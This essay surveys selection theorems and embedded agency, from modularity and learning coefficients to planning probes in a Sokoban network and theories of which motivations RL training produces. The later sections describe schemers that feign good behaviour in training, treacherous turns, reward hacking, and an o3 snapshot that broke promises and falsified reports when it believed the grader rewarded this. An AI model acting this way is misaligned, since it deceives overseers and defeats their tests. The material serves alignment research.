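Edouard Harris, commenting on Wentworth's 2021 essay, suggested that competition could supply the necessary variety. Even if an environment is simple at first, after a few rounds of selection most of the complexity each individual faces will come from its competitors. This is an effect of embeddedness, since the population is part of the environment its members adapt to. The argument would apply to animals and traders but not to ordinary neural network training, which Harris describes as selection without competition.

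A proof of the bits argument would settle part of the subsystem alignment problem by showing when a search over programs finds a program that itself searches. It would not show what that program's objective would be.

### How wide is a peak?

The bits argument concerns optima that survive changes in the environment, which Wentworth calls robust. Selection works from a limited sample of situations, and he expects the noise in that sample to favour robust systems. He separately argues that broad optima, which survive small changes to the system itself, should be modular, meaning that the system consists of parts that interact in only a few ways.

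One of his arguments uses calculus. Suppose a system has two parameters, and x and y are their distances from the best values. Close to the optimum, the loss in performance is approximately

½(ax² + 2bxy + cy²).

Here a and c measure how quickly performance falls when one parameter changes alone, and b measures how strongly the two interact. The determinant, ac − b², is a common measure of the peak's width. Wentworth points out that the determinant shrinks as the interaction gets stronger, and concludes that the peak is broadest when the interaction is weak.

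This conclusion appears to be backwards, because a smaller determinant means a broader peak. The area in which the loss stays below a small amount ε is

2πε / √(ac − b²).

If a and c are both 2 and there is no interaction, the determinant is 4 and the area is about 3.14ε. With an interaction of 1.5, the determinant falls to 1.75 and the area rises by 51%, to about 4.75ε. The interaction increases the area because an increase in one parameter can partly cancel the effect of a decrease in the other. No commenter on Wentworth's essay mentions the problem.

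His conclusion that weak interaction broadens a peak would hold if we compared peaks with the same parameter ranges. With an interaction of 1.5, each parameter can move about one and a half times as far as before if the other moves to compensate. A peak without interaction that allowed each parameter this whole range would have an area of about 7.18ε, which is larger than the area with interaction. But if mutations change only one parameter at a time, the loss depends only on a and c, so the interaction makes no difference.

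If the interaction is 2, the loss becomes (x + y)². The parameters can then cancel each other, the determinant is zero, and the formula gives an infinite area. Large neural networks have many such flat directions, so we cannot use the determinant to tell which of two solutions is broader.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides a measure that works in these cases. The measure is based on how quickly the volume of parameter settings with loss below ε, within some bounded region, shrinks as ε gets smaller. If that volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, ignoring a possible logarithmic factor, then λ is the learning coefficient, and a lower λ means a broader optimum.

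| Loss near the optimum | Learning coefficient | Volume left when ε is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1% |
| x² + y⁴ | ¾ | about 3% |
| (x + y)² | ½ | 10% |

An ordinary peak has a coefficient equal to half its number of parameters, whether the interaction is 0 or 1.5. Interaction lowers the coefficient only if it creates a flat direction. The coefficient matters most with a lot of data. If two solutions fit 10,000 observations equally well and their coefficients differ by ½, Bayesian learning favours the broader one by a factor of roughly √10,000, or 100. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so it may not have the same bias.

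The learning coefficient also helps assess a better argument of Wentworth's. Suppose part of a system has ten parameters but affects everything else through only two numbers. The parameters can then typically vary in eight independent ways without changing either number. This part typically contributes 1 to the learning coefficient, compared with 5 if all ten parameters had to be exactly right. A modular system can therefore have a very broad optimum. But breadth doesn't require modules, since the flat direction in (x + y)² exists only because the parameters interact.

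### Where modules come from

Living things are modular at many scales. Biologists can make a bacterium follow a different chemical by swapping its receptor circuits, and can turn a fly's antennae into legs by changing particular genes. Such changes would rarely work if every gene affected everything.

A 2005 simulation by the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggests that changing environments can produce this modularity. They evolved electronic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect whether exactly one of the first two inputs was on *and* exactly one of the last two was on. Another goal replaced the "and" with "or". Circuits that evolved towards a single goal were usually not modular. When the goal kept switching, the circuits developed a separate part for each pair of inputs, so only the connection between the parts had to change.

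Wentworth concludes from simulations of this kind that modularity comes from robustness to variation in the environment. The variation has to be modular too, as it is when two goals share the same subproblems. He would expect real-world variation to be modular if his conjecture about natural abstractions is true. In 2021, he knew of no general theorem that predicted modular systems, and a project began looking for such theorems in 2022. They might show when evolution or training produces separate modules for modelling, search and goals, as his agent structure problem requires.

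Charlie Steiner doubted that broad optima explain the modularity of animal bodies. He thought modularity seemed to exist to let small mutations make big changes that aren't automatically harmful, such as adding a body segment. Modular bodies would then have the advantage of adapting quickly, whereas at a broad optimum small mutations make little difference. The circuit simulation fits Steiner's account well, since its changing goal favoured modules.

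### Plans inside a puzzle-solving network

Researchers can also look for search directly in trained systems. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network has no built-in world model or planning algorithm. But it repeats the same computation three times before each move, and its memory has a position for each square of the board.

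Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed which concepts a planner would use in this game. One was the direction in which the player will next push a box off a given square, if that ever happens. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict this direction from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stores for the square. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the answer.

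The predictions form paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The paths seem to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network abandons a short route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the network wait for five moves at the start of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation per game. The paths became better predictions of its later moves during the wait.

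The paths could still have been a by-product that played no part in the network's choices. To test this, the researchers built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They changed the network's memory to mark the short route as one it would never use and the start of the long route as part of its plan. They counted how often the network solved the puzzle by the long route, and compared this with the effect of random changes of a similar size.

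| Layer changed | Player's route: targeted change | Player's route: random change | Box's route: targeted change | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The targeted changes worked much more often, especially in the last layer. Random changes also worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network at all. There was further evidence from training, where extra computing time began to help the network solve more puzzles at about the same stage as the probes began to find clear plans in its memory.

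This is good evidence that selection for performance can produce planning without anyone designing a planner. It also fits the bits argument, because the network receives a different layout for each puzzle at run time and can reuse its weights for each round of search. However, researchers often use Sokoban because it tests planning well. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but left open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

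The network also doesn't clearly have the structure Wentworth has in mind. It has one goal, whereas his search process accepts many. The paths the probes reveal are both plans and predictions, and Bush and colleagues did not identify a separate world model that the search uses. In this respect, the network resembles Flint's agent, which never separates modelling from planning.

### Language models and their surroundings

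It is less clear whether language models search internally. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) presents them as vast collections of shallow circuits that each do a small piece of work. One commenter suggested that gradient descent favours such circuits because it adjusts each weight to improve performance on particular examples. Evolution instead tests random changes over whole lifetimes, so a general ability to learn can be useful many times. Another commenter replied that evolution mostly produces narrow intelligence too, and that human brains are an exception. If the first commenter is right, a theorem about which structures evolution favours may not apply to gradient descent, even when both select for the same behaviour.

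Shallow circuits don't rule out search by the model as a whole. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each step can use the text written so far, so the model could carry out a long search in writing even if no single step performs one. Sceptics in the discussion pointed out that each piece of text carries only about ten bits of information. Others replied that later steps can also use the network's internal activity from earlier steps, which holds much more information.

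When companies turn language models into agents, they add structure outside the network. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that stores an agent's memories, runs its tools, and decides when to stop or try again. Engineers wrote this software, so training did not select it. Someone who examines only the network could therefore miss parts that make the system behave like an agent. In brains, by contrast, prediction is closely connected with memory and the control of movement.

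The paper also notes that language models learn from text written by people pursuing goals. A model can pick up a good way to break down a task from this text without discovering it by trial and error. Garrabrant's longer conjecture could therefore be true even of a language model that did no searching, because the people who wrote its training text had already done it.

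## Can theory predict which goals training gives a system?

A researcher who finds a search process inside a trained system still has to determine its goal. The Sokoban network pushes boxes onto targets, but a network whose only goal was to end each puzzle would do the same if solving the puzzle were the quickest way to end it. The two networks would behave differently only in a puzzle that could be ended faster without solving it. Subsystem alignment includes the problem of getting the first kind of network rather than the second, so it depends more directly than the other subproblems on what a selection process produces.

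### How an agent acquires parts with other goals

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why an agent might contain parts that work against it. The agent may split a task into subgoals, so that a house-building agent ends up with a part that optimizes only for stairs. It may give a part the larger goal, but convincing the rest of the agent that the part serves this goal may be easier than serving it. Or the agent may search through many possible solutions to a problem, some of which pursue goals of their own.

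A designer who knew how to delegate robustly might be able to prevent the problems with subgoals and instructions through careful design. Search is harder to make safe, because an agent eventually divides a problem as far as it knows how, and then has to try things and accept whatever the search finds that works.

Even parts that a designer understands can be dangerous if one becomes more capable than another. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may learn to fool the first instead of achieving anything. They conclude that a design should not depend on its parts staying equally powerful.

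A mesa-optimiser's objective only has to serve the original objective in the cases the search tests. It should also be easier to pursue, since a program that repeats the same search would be no improvement. Demski and Garrabrant therefore expect learned objectives to resemble good rules of thumb. If the original goal is to make pizza, the mesa-optimiser may aim to knead dough and chop ingredients. This works well until the kitchen is stocked with ready-made bases, when the program keeps making dough that is no longer needed.

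Developers can reduce such failures by training on more varied cases, but they can't cover everything. To remove every difference between training and use, they would have to run an exact model of the whole relevant future repeatedly during training.

### What testing cannot rule out

A mesa-optimiser may also learn that it is in training. It might then do well on the original objective only so that its developers keep it, while it watches for signs that training has ended. Once it sees them, it might pursue its own objective instead, a change that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

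Ordinary testing gives little protection against this. If a system passes 10,000 tests, and the tests are a random sample of the situations it will face, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three cases in 10,000. But a system that can recognise a test can save its failure for when nobody is testing it and failure does the most damage. Developers could stage many fake releases during training, so that the system can't tell which release is real. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to work slowly, because training methods optimise average performance and a treacherous turn may happen only once.

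A simplified problem shows how bad the worst case is. Suppose we want a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. We can't understand the program's code, so we can only run it and watch. Let BB(L) be the longest time that any program of length L runs before printing its first 0, ignoring programs that never print one. To be sure that an unknown program of length L is safe, we have to watch it for BB(L).

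BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. The original version gives the longest that a simple computing machine can run before stopping, which is 107 steps for a machine with four internal states and 47,176,870 for one with five. With six, the number exceeds a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below. Averaging over programs does not help, because even if only one program of length L fails this late and all the others are easy to judge, BB(L) divided by the number of programs still outgrows every computable function. Limiting the program's computing time does not help either, since a slightly longer program can wait much longer before it prints a 0.

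The argument is about whether an observer who can't read the code can be certain that a program won't fail late. It doesn't show that training often produces programs that do. To judge how likely that is, we need either a way to inspect the trained system or a theory of which programs training tends to produce.

### Counting goals

One such theory counts the goals that fit the training data. Few of these would make a system behave well because it wants what its developers want. But almost any long-term goal gives a system that understands its situation a reason to behave well, since its developers might otherwise change it or decide not to release it. A system that behaves well in training to help it pursue some other goal later is called a schemer. If most of the goals that fit the training data belong to schemers, training seems likely to produce one. Joe Carlsmith examined this argument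 in a 2023 report on scheming. Mallen and Shlegeris also accept, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), that there are, in some sense, vastly more possible schemers than systems that simply want reward.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which ones training will produce, because a similar count would imply that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network learns to label some pictures as cats or dogs and then sees ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to label the new pictures, all consistent with the pictures it learned from, but only 11 get at least nine right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. In practice networks often do well, so training must strongly favour some solutions. Thorstad's Dreamland example shows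 the same weakness in arguments that most goals lead to power-seeking.

Defenders of the argument reply that we should weight goals before counting them. One option is to weight them by simplicity, halving a goal's weight for each extra bit in its description. Suppose there are 1,024 equally complicated long-term goals. Picking one takes ten bits, so each has 1/1,024 of the weight of a goal that requires no such choice. Together, the long-term goals weigh exactly as much as that one goal, so their large number makes no difference.

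The comparison then depends on how many bits each side needs for other things. If a schemer needs five more bits for the reasoning that connects good behaviour to its goal, schemers as a group have 1/32 of the rival goal's weight. If the rival also needs five more bits to specify what the developers want, their weights are equal again.

Another option is to weight solutions by the volume of parameter settings that produce them. A small difference in the learning coefficient can then matter more than the number of competing solutions. With 10,000 observations, a solution whose coefficient is lower by 1 outweighs a thousand narrower solutions combined.

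The weighted argument is easier to defend than the simple count, but it doesn't yet favour either side. Its conclusion depends on how many bits or parameters a real network would need for each goal, and gradient descent may not follow either weighting.

### Which motivations get reinforced

Mallen and Shlegeris treat an AI system's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the system that influence what it does. A cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by scoring its outputs, strengthens the patterns that lead to high scores. To predict which patterns will end up with influence, they ask what each would make the system do and whether training would strengthen the pattern as a result.

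In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result. Suppose a programming system earns a point for each of ten tests its code passes, but one test is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. A system that wants to write correct code scores nine, while one that wants reward scores ten. A system that wants to fill the distant future with paperclips also scores ten if it realises that a high score will help it gain influence. So does a system with a collection of narrow wants, if one of them is to pass faulty tests.

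These systems might behave very differently if the developers openly and credibly offered a high reward for doing something harmful:

| What the system wants | Score in training | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| What its developers intend | Lower if the reward is flawed | Refuses |
| Reward | Maximum | Accepts |
| Influence after its release | Maximum | Refuses, so that it still gets released |
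| A distant goal, such as paperclips | Maximum | Probably refuses, for the same reason |
| A patchwork of narrow things | Maximum, if the mixture is right | Depends on the mixture |

Training can't select between motivations that earn the same score. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian updating. If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. Similarly, if two motivations produce behavior that reinforces them equally, which one the system ends up with depends on everything else that makes one more likely than the other. They call these other factors the prior.

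Part of the prior comes from a language model's pretraining text. Many current models probably never discover some of the tricks that would raise their score, so training cannot reinforce those tricks. A system that wants to write correct code may therefore survive training even though, in theory, another motivation would earn more reward. Simplicity may favour a single general motivation over a collection of narrower ones. Speed may favour reward-seekers over schemers, because a schemer has to work out each time why reward is useful. A schemer that spends all of training pursuing reward may also lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker.

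A patchwork of narrow wants may also fail to help a system in a new environment, though the system may still know which actions would earn reward. Training will then strengthen whichever general motivation makes it act on that knowledge. However, developers may use only a few kinds of reward, and a system could then do perfectly well with one narrow want for each.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward has no special status, since a system might instead want some other close cause of being selected and do equally well in training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* presents this as an opportunity too. If training determines a system's actions more tightly than its motivations, developers may be able to give it good motivations even when some training tasks reward bad behaviour.

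The behavioral selection model leaves out some processes that could matter a lot. For example, if an early penalty stops a system from ever trying a trick again, its final motivations will depend on the order of events in training, which the model doesn't account for. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, says the most important omission is how a system's own reflection can change what it wants.

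Another danger is that the model could explain any result. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that every possible system can be described as a collection of motivations, each for exactly the action the system takes in one situation. Shah makes the same point about the twitching robot, whose behaviour maximises a utility function written to fit it. The model makes a prediction that could turn out wrong only when someone lists the candidate motivations in advance and says which ones a given kind of training will favour.

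### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested one such prediction. The researchers expected RL to make models focus more on their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, because finding out what the grader rewards is a good strategy under almost any scoring rule.

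A model whose goal is the grader's approval and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, claiming that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of programming. A similar set claimed that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on both sets, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader more than the other copy does, the model puts the grader's preference ahead of the leadership's.

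The method needs two authorities with opposite preferences. In early trials with only one, models often inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users. The researchers also did not state the preferences in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

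To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

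They then examined four snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, in which the model received no safety training. From each snapshot they made 36 altered copies, covering three features of programming style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly in later snapshots, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Their preferences among the other three authorities changed much less.

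Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Snapshot | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
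|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference between the snapshots. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The late snapshot's honesty therefore seems to have depended heavily on what the model thought the grader wanted.

The researchers also tested models that others had trained to reward-hack, or get high scores by cheating. On one feature of programming style, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15.

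A model with only a collection of fixed habits would not respond like this to new information about the grader, so the results are evidence against that explanation for the late o3 snapshot. They do not show the model's ultimate goal, because a schemer trying to get through training would also side with the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both schemers and models that seek reward for its own sake.

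The trend may also not hold across models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, and neither study isolated the difference that explains the conflicting results.

### Equations for how traits spread

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for RL. Let s measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that response's probability. If the trait is visible in the response itself, then

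change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive if training tends to strengthen responses that show the trait. For example, suppose half of a model's answers copy a hint from the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of each copied answer by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, and the share of copied answers rises from 50% to 55%. Traits measured from a network's internal activity need a second term, because training may change how much of the trait the same response involves.

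A trait can spread in this way even if it isn't rewarded directly. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each question came with a hint, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The changes they calculated from the equation closely matched those they measured.

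To calculate ω, the researchers needed the model as it was after each training step, so this match does not mean that the equation predicted the outcome. The equation shows how selection produced a change that has already happened.

The rewards allowed a simple forecast. With four options, guessing earns an average of 0.25 points per question. Copying a hint that is right 75% of the time earns 0.75, so copying should spread unless the model learns arithmetic quickly enough not to need the hint. Copying a hint that is right 10% of the time earns less than guessing, so training should discourage it. This forecast relies on assumptions about which strategies the model will try and how fast it can learn each one, which the Price equation does not provide.

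*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It lets researchers test arguments they have so far made only in words. Researchers must first choose a trait they can count. The framework does not derive which traits an environment favours, so it is not a selection theorem.

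It comes closer with its prediction that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose each environment has a trick that works only there. Reward-seeking works everywhere but starts out a million times less likely than any trick. Training lasts 200 steps, and each step multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in the current environment by 1.1.

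| Number of environments | Steps in each | Odds of reward-seeking against the local trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 100 | about 1 to 73 |
| 5 | 40 | about 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 20 | about 28 to 1 |

With a single environment, training strengthens the trick and reward-seeking equally, so the trick keeps its lead. With ten, each trick is strengthened in only a tenth of the steps, while every step strengthens reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. Enough variety in the environments can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at first. Offsetting each tenfold drop in its starting probability takes roughly the same proportional increase in variety.

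This has the form of a selection theorem, since it connects a class of environments with a kind of strategy. But it assumes that the model tries reward-seeking often enough for training to reinforce it. A strategy with a one in a million chance of being tried might never appear in 200 steps, and the tricks would then win in every row of the table. It also assumes that one general strategy works everywhere and that the model can't learn another that works equally well, such as following its developers' intentions. If the graders reward exactly what the developers intend, variety would favour both strategies.

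### From forecasting to prevention

So far, these theories predict the pressures training exerts better than the goals it produces. Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to grow during o3's training, and it did. Nobody derived from theory how much it would grow, and the failure to find the effect in Olmo 3 shows that the conditions for it are still unclear. For a system that scores perfectly in training, the behavioural selection model leaves several possible motivations, including the most dangerous ones.

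Even a rough forecast can help if it identifies something that developers can change. In the example with ten tests, the system whose goal was to write correct code lost a point because of the faulty test. Developers could repair the test, or they could tell the system during training to pass every test, including faulty ones, so that a system that follows instructions also scores ten. The second method, called inoculation prompting, removes the pressure against following instructions without requiring a perfect reward.

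Developers also inspect their models before releasing them, which adds another round of selection. Suppose that of 100 possible training outcomes, 30 are systems with the intended motivation, 60 are reward-seekers and 10 are schemers. If an inspection catches 90% of the reward-seekers but only 10% of the schemers, 30 good systems, 6 reward-seekers and 9 schemers remain. The share of good systems rises from 30% to 67%, but the share of schemers also rises, from 10% to 20%. Repeating the inspection would not remove the schemers that can pass it. Rewarding a system's individual steps instead of its results would not help either, because, as Mallen and Shlegeris point out, a schemer can earn that kind of reward just as well.

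Methods that read a network's internal computations could reveal more than its outputs do, because a system has little deliberate control over how its low-level activity looks. They would also weaken the Busy Beaver argument, which applies to observers who see only a program's output. But these methods can still fail for practical reasons, for example if developers train a model until a faulty detector stops reporting problems.

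Demski and Garrabrant asked for a design method, which even a good forecast would not provide. If a theorem gave the probability that a search would produce a schemer, an agent like Emmy would still have to decide whether to run the search. A low probability might not reassure her, since a single powerful mesa-optimiser could prevent her from ever correcting the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it may be better to solve problems by "figuring things out" than by massive search. They then ask how anyone can solve a problem they don't yet know how to solve, other than by trying things.

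## Is the question still how an ideal agent should reason?

Evolution works only by trial and error, yet it has produced some animals that can also find solutions by thinking. Wentworth's programme grew out of the idea that theorists could learn about embedded agency by studying such products of selection. They might learn how an agent ought to reason, or only how the agents that survive happen to reason.

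### Maps, bacteria and markets

Wentworth (2019) argued in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* that most problems of embedded agency come down to abstraction, which means discarding information about a system while keeping enough to predict some aspects of it. A street map leaves out potholes and power lines but still shows how far apart two places are. An agent smaller than its world needs a map of this kind. Wentworth therefore wanted to know which questions a given map can answer, and how to make the smallest map that answers a given set of questions.

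The hardest maps to understand are those that change what they describe. Suppose 1,000 drivers follow a traffic map of two roads, each of which takes ten minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. If the map recommends the same road to everyone, that road takes 30 minutes, while the empty one would have taken ten. If it picks a road at random for each driver, both roads take about 20 minutes, and a forecast of 20 minutes is about right. Wentworth expected a good theory of ordinary maps to supply the rules for maps like this one.

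Wentworth approached the other subproblems in the same way. To make decisions, an agent needs a causal map on which it can locate itself, so that it can work out what would follow from an action it won't take. To improve itself safely, it needs a map of how it makes maps, and a way to translate its goals from an old map to a better one. To keep its parts aligned, it has to recognise other map-makers, including any inside itself. He thought the question of how an agent should treat copies of itself could wait until such a theory existed.

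A commenter doubted that ordinary maps are a good enough guide. For example, a map that marks a café as always empty may keep customers away and so stay accurate, which suggests that accuracy can't be the only standard for a map that influences its territory. The commenter also suspected that an agent's ordinary uncertainty differs in kind from the randomness that gets it out of a paradox, although theorists use probability for both.

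In another 2019 essay, *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, Wentworth suggested why he and Demski often disagreed. Someone designing an agent needs only one design with very strong properties, even if most agents lack them, while someone describing existing agents needs results that cover all of them and will settle for weaker properties. Logical induction was a major step for designers, but bacteria and cats probably don't contain logical inductors. Wentworth counted himself among the describers and most of MIRI's embedded agency researchers among the designers. He thought that world-models mattered to both groups, but that robust delegation had little to do with existing agents.

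Wentworth's own interest came from biology and finance. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he explains how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. Its measurements are very noisy, so it tracks whether the concentration is rising over time. It keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk as if the bacterium had goals and a model of its surroundings, but their equations describe only chemical reactions. Wentworth wanted a way to get from the equations to the goals and the model.

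He proposed picking real systems that seem to behave like agents, applying the best available theory to them, and repairing the theory if it fails. He accepted that existing agents don't deliberately redesign themselves, whereas an advanced AI might, but pointed out that physicists had to understand Newton's gravity before Einstein's. In a later essay, he asked how an evolved agent would model itself. He hoped to use the answer to test theories of embedded world-models and decision theory. The selection theorems programme followed in 2021.

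### Surviving and choosing well

A test of this kind could show whether a theory correctly predicts how evolved agents see themselves, but not whether the agents are right to see themselves that way.

Betting provides a simple example of the difference. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* presents the Kelly criterion only as a prediction of which bettors will succeed. Demski questions whether their long-run success gives anyone a reason to bet as they do. In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, he considers a strategy that breaks even in the typical case, when wins and losses balance. A bettor who starts with $100 may have $400 after slightly good luck and $25 after slightly bad luck, and the average of the two is $212.50. Someone who wants the highest expected wealth should therefore like this strategy. More bets don't change that, because the *share* of wins settles down but the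 number of surplus wins or losses does not, and each one multiplies the bettor's wealth.

Demski thinks a better argument is Wentworth's observation that Kelly betting also leads to the highest median wealth, and the highest wealth at any other fixed percentile. This gives anyone who cares about the median a reason to follow the rule, whereas the fact that Kelly bettors outgrow their rivals is a reason only for someone who wants to outgrow rivals.

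Demski and Garrabrant had raised a more basic difficulty with judging agents from outside. We can easily see that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should take the ten, because whoever writes down the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, and can try out different agents in the agent's place. In their view, making this division is "most of the work". In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring defined the intelligence of an embedded agent by imagining a superintelligent designer outside the world who chooses which agent to put into it. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar complaint about this definition, since Emmy can't leave her universe to decide what she should be.

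Selection theorems also describe agents from the outside. The theorist specifies how well each possible agent would do and then proves which ones do best. That specification already contains what Emmy needs to work out, as does the list of bets in a coherence theorem.

A real selection process, however, is part of the world and needs no such specification. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) contrasts such processes with controllers. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, so we need counterfactuals to judge how well it steered, comparing that path with others it might have taken.

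Emmy is a controller, because she will take only one action. Evolution is a selection process that produces controllers. Knowing which controllers survive wouldn't by itself help any of them evaluate a path they don't take, but if some survivors have a good way to do this, a theorist might find it by looking inside them.

Controllers can also contain selection processes. A chess program examines many moves in its model of the game, but makes only one on the real board. Demski thinks searching within a model is the best known way to build a powerful controller, though the model limits how well the search can do. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's model is at fault, not its search.

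Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same system, and he doesn't claim that the distinction is sharp. We can ask from outside how well a system performs, or look inside it for beliefs, goals and plans. Decision theorists usually take the inside view, while selection theorems are attempts to infer what is inside from performance. Demski ended the essay unsure how decision theory can apply to things in the world at all.

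### Describing agents and designing them

The best evidence that Wentworth kept to the original question is in *Embedded Agency*. Near the beginning, Demski and Garrabrant ask, "In broad terms, how does it work?" They argue that even if there are no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent, the mystery remains, because intelligent agents do *something* in the real world to make decisions. They also wonder whether people implicitly follow something like updateless decision theory, which is a question about people, and whether it might be a good model of decision-making even if they don't, which is a separate question about an ideal.

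MacDermott (2023), in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, nevertheless sums up the survey as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI", a search for an ideal agent. He proposes a counterpart to each subproblem for researchers who want to describe the agents that exist:

| Subproblem | Question about an ideal agent | Question about existing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Which implications of its choices should an agent care about? | Which physical events count as an agent's actions and observations? |
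| Embedded world-models | How can an agent model a world larger than itself? | What components do agents have, and how do they work? |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent make sure its successors are aligned with it? | How far do agents pass on their goals? |
| Subsystem alignment | What if an agent's parts have their own goals? | When do agents contain other agents, or combine into larger ones? |

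Describers also have to determine which parts of the world contain agents, and how close those agents come to the ideal. MacDermott sees no equivalent problem for designers. In reply to a comment, he compares designing agents to writing a perfect chess program, and describing them to summarising how a given program plays. A person could attempt the summary without knowing the rules of chess.

MacDermott thinks that researchers have largely given up hope of building a safe AI by hand from a theory of ideal agency, because ordinary AI has advanced too quickly. That makes it more urgent to describe existing agents, but we could apply the answers to ideal agents only if existing agents resembled them.

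In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes the ideal agent as a limit that real agents approach, with people closer to it than *E. coli* and both much closer than a rock. He therefore treats real agents as evidence about the ideal, and takes a mismatch between the two as a strong hint that the theory of the ideal is wrong.

Wentworth's main example shows how hard it can be to interpret a mismatch. In the interview, he cites the fact that markets have no utility function as evidence that the coherence theorems give the wrong picture of ideal agency. A year later, after his discussions with Soares, he and Lorell argued that a committee with gaps in its preferences could do better by agreeing to close them. If they are right, a market with such gaps falls short of the ideal, and the original theory may have been closer to the truth. Wentworth changed his mind because of an argument about what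 the members of a committee would have reason to do, not because of an observation of markets.

### The same argument in economics

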